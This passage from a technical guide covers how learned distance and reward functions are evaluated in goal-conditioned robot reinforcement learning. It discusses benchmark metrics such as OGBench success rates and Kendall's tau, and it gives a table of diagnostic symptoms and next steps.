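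Researchers need to repeat the whole test whenever the distance changes. If an update halves all the distances, for example, an average return of −400 rises to −200 even though the robot behaves exactly as before. To separate changes in the distance from changes in behavior, researchers can keep a fixed set of recorded attempts and recompute their rewards with each new version of the distance. They should also keep the test of success fixed, because a threshold on the learned distance can become easier to meet as the policy improves.

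Updating the reward is often worth this trouble. In Wu and colleagues' real-robot experiments, updating the success-probability model led to success rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher than keeping it fixed, with the same amount of data and policy training.

### What current benchmarks measure

OGBench has 85 datasets, and each of its tasks has five start-goal pairs. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the policy reaches the goal, so OGBench tests the learned distance only indirectly, through the policy. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have stayed there or fallen over.

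Such a score can provide little information about the distance, as two of the benchmark's reference methods show. GCIVL and HIQL learn the same kind of value function, but HIQL uses it to train a hierarchy of two policies. In a large ant maze, GCIVL reached 16% of goals and HIQL 91%. When a robot arm had to move a single cube, GCIVL succeeded 53% of the time and HIQL 15%. Using success to measure the value function would therefore lead to opposite conclusions on the two tasks.

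Comparing success rates in OGBench's large and teleporter mazes, which are the same size, can help reveal optimism in a learned distance. For a point robot, Quasimetric RL fell from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleporter maze, while GCIVL scored 45% in both. This fits Quasimetric RL's tendency to treat lucky jumps as short routes. But for the ant robot, GCIVL rose from 16% in the large maze to 39% in the teleporter maze, perhaps because some jumps shorten the trip. The difference between the two mazes therefore doesn't measure optimism alone.

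Recent evaluations of reward models test the predictions more directly. Huang and colleagues used RBM-EVAL-OOD, which contains 976 recordings of failed, mediocre and successful attempts from six datasets. The model should rank better attempts above worse ones. The score is *Kendall's tau*, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Their model averaged 0.704, which means it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly if there are no ties, but its scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.45 to 1.

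A ranking doesn't test whether the predicted distances are the right size, because doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged. It also compares whole attempts, so a model could rank them perfectly and still give poor guidance in the middle of each one.

| Evaluation | What it measures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench | Share of goals reached | The policy |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD | Order of whole attempts by quality | The order of the predictions, not their size |
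| Forward and backward video | Whether predictions change in the right direction | The order within an attempt, not the size |
| Huang and colleagues' test on unseen tasks | Error in seconds | The distance, along recorded attempts only |
| Bohlinger and Peters' maze test | Correlation with steps remaining | The order of the distances, for successful attempts only |

A learned distance that predicts well on recordings still needs to be tested in training, because a learned reward can make a working policy worse. Huang and colleagues used their model's distances for reward shaping on real-robot tasks and reached 72.5% success, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, training with the reward model Robometer lowered success on LIBERO's longest tasks by 13.8 percentage points.

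### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match the successful attempts but are shorter than the capped mean | The distance ignores failures | Include censored attempts, or choose a distance that accounts for failure |
| Accurate nearby, almost constant far away | The recordings are too short | Record longer attempts, or bootstrap with multi-step targets |
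| Retrained networks agree with each other but not with the arrivals | Bias that all the networks share | Use fewer bootstrapped links; don't just average more networks |
| Retrained networks disagree, but their mean matches the arrivals | High variance | Average several networks; collect more attempts if the spread comes from the data |
| The same distance up and down a ledge | A symmetric distance | Use a distance that depends on direction |
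| A trip looks much shorter than its two halves through the only doorway | A false shortcut | Collect attempts on both sides of the wall and retrain |
| A state looks near, but the agent never reaches the goal from it | A decoy, or a weak policy | Try a second controller; if it fails too, add the failed attempts to the training data |
| The reward rises, but the independent measure does not | A decoy, or an objective that leaves something out | Watch the attempts with the highest reward and see where they end |
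| The policy fails even with the exact distance | The objective or the policy training | Change the objective, or test the policy on nearby goals |
| The reward jumps after an update, but success does not | The scale of the distance changed | Recompute the rewards of a fixed set of attempts |
| Success rises by the learned threshold but not by a sensor | The region that counts as the goal has grown | Measure success with a fixed test |
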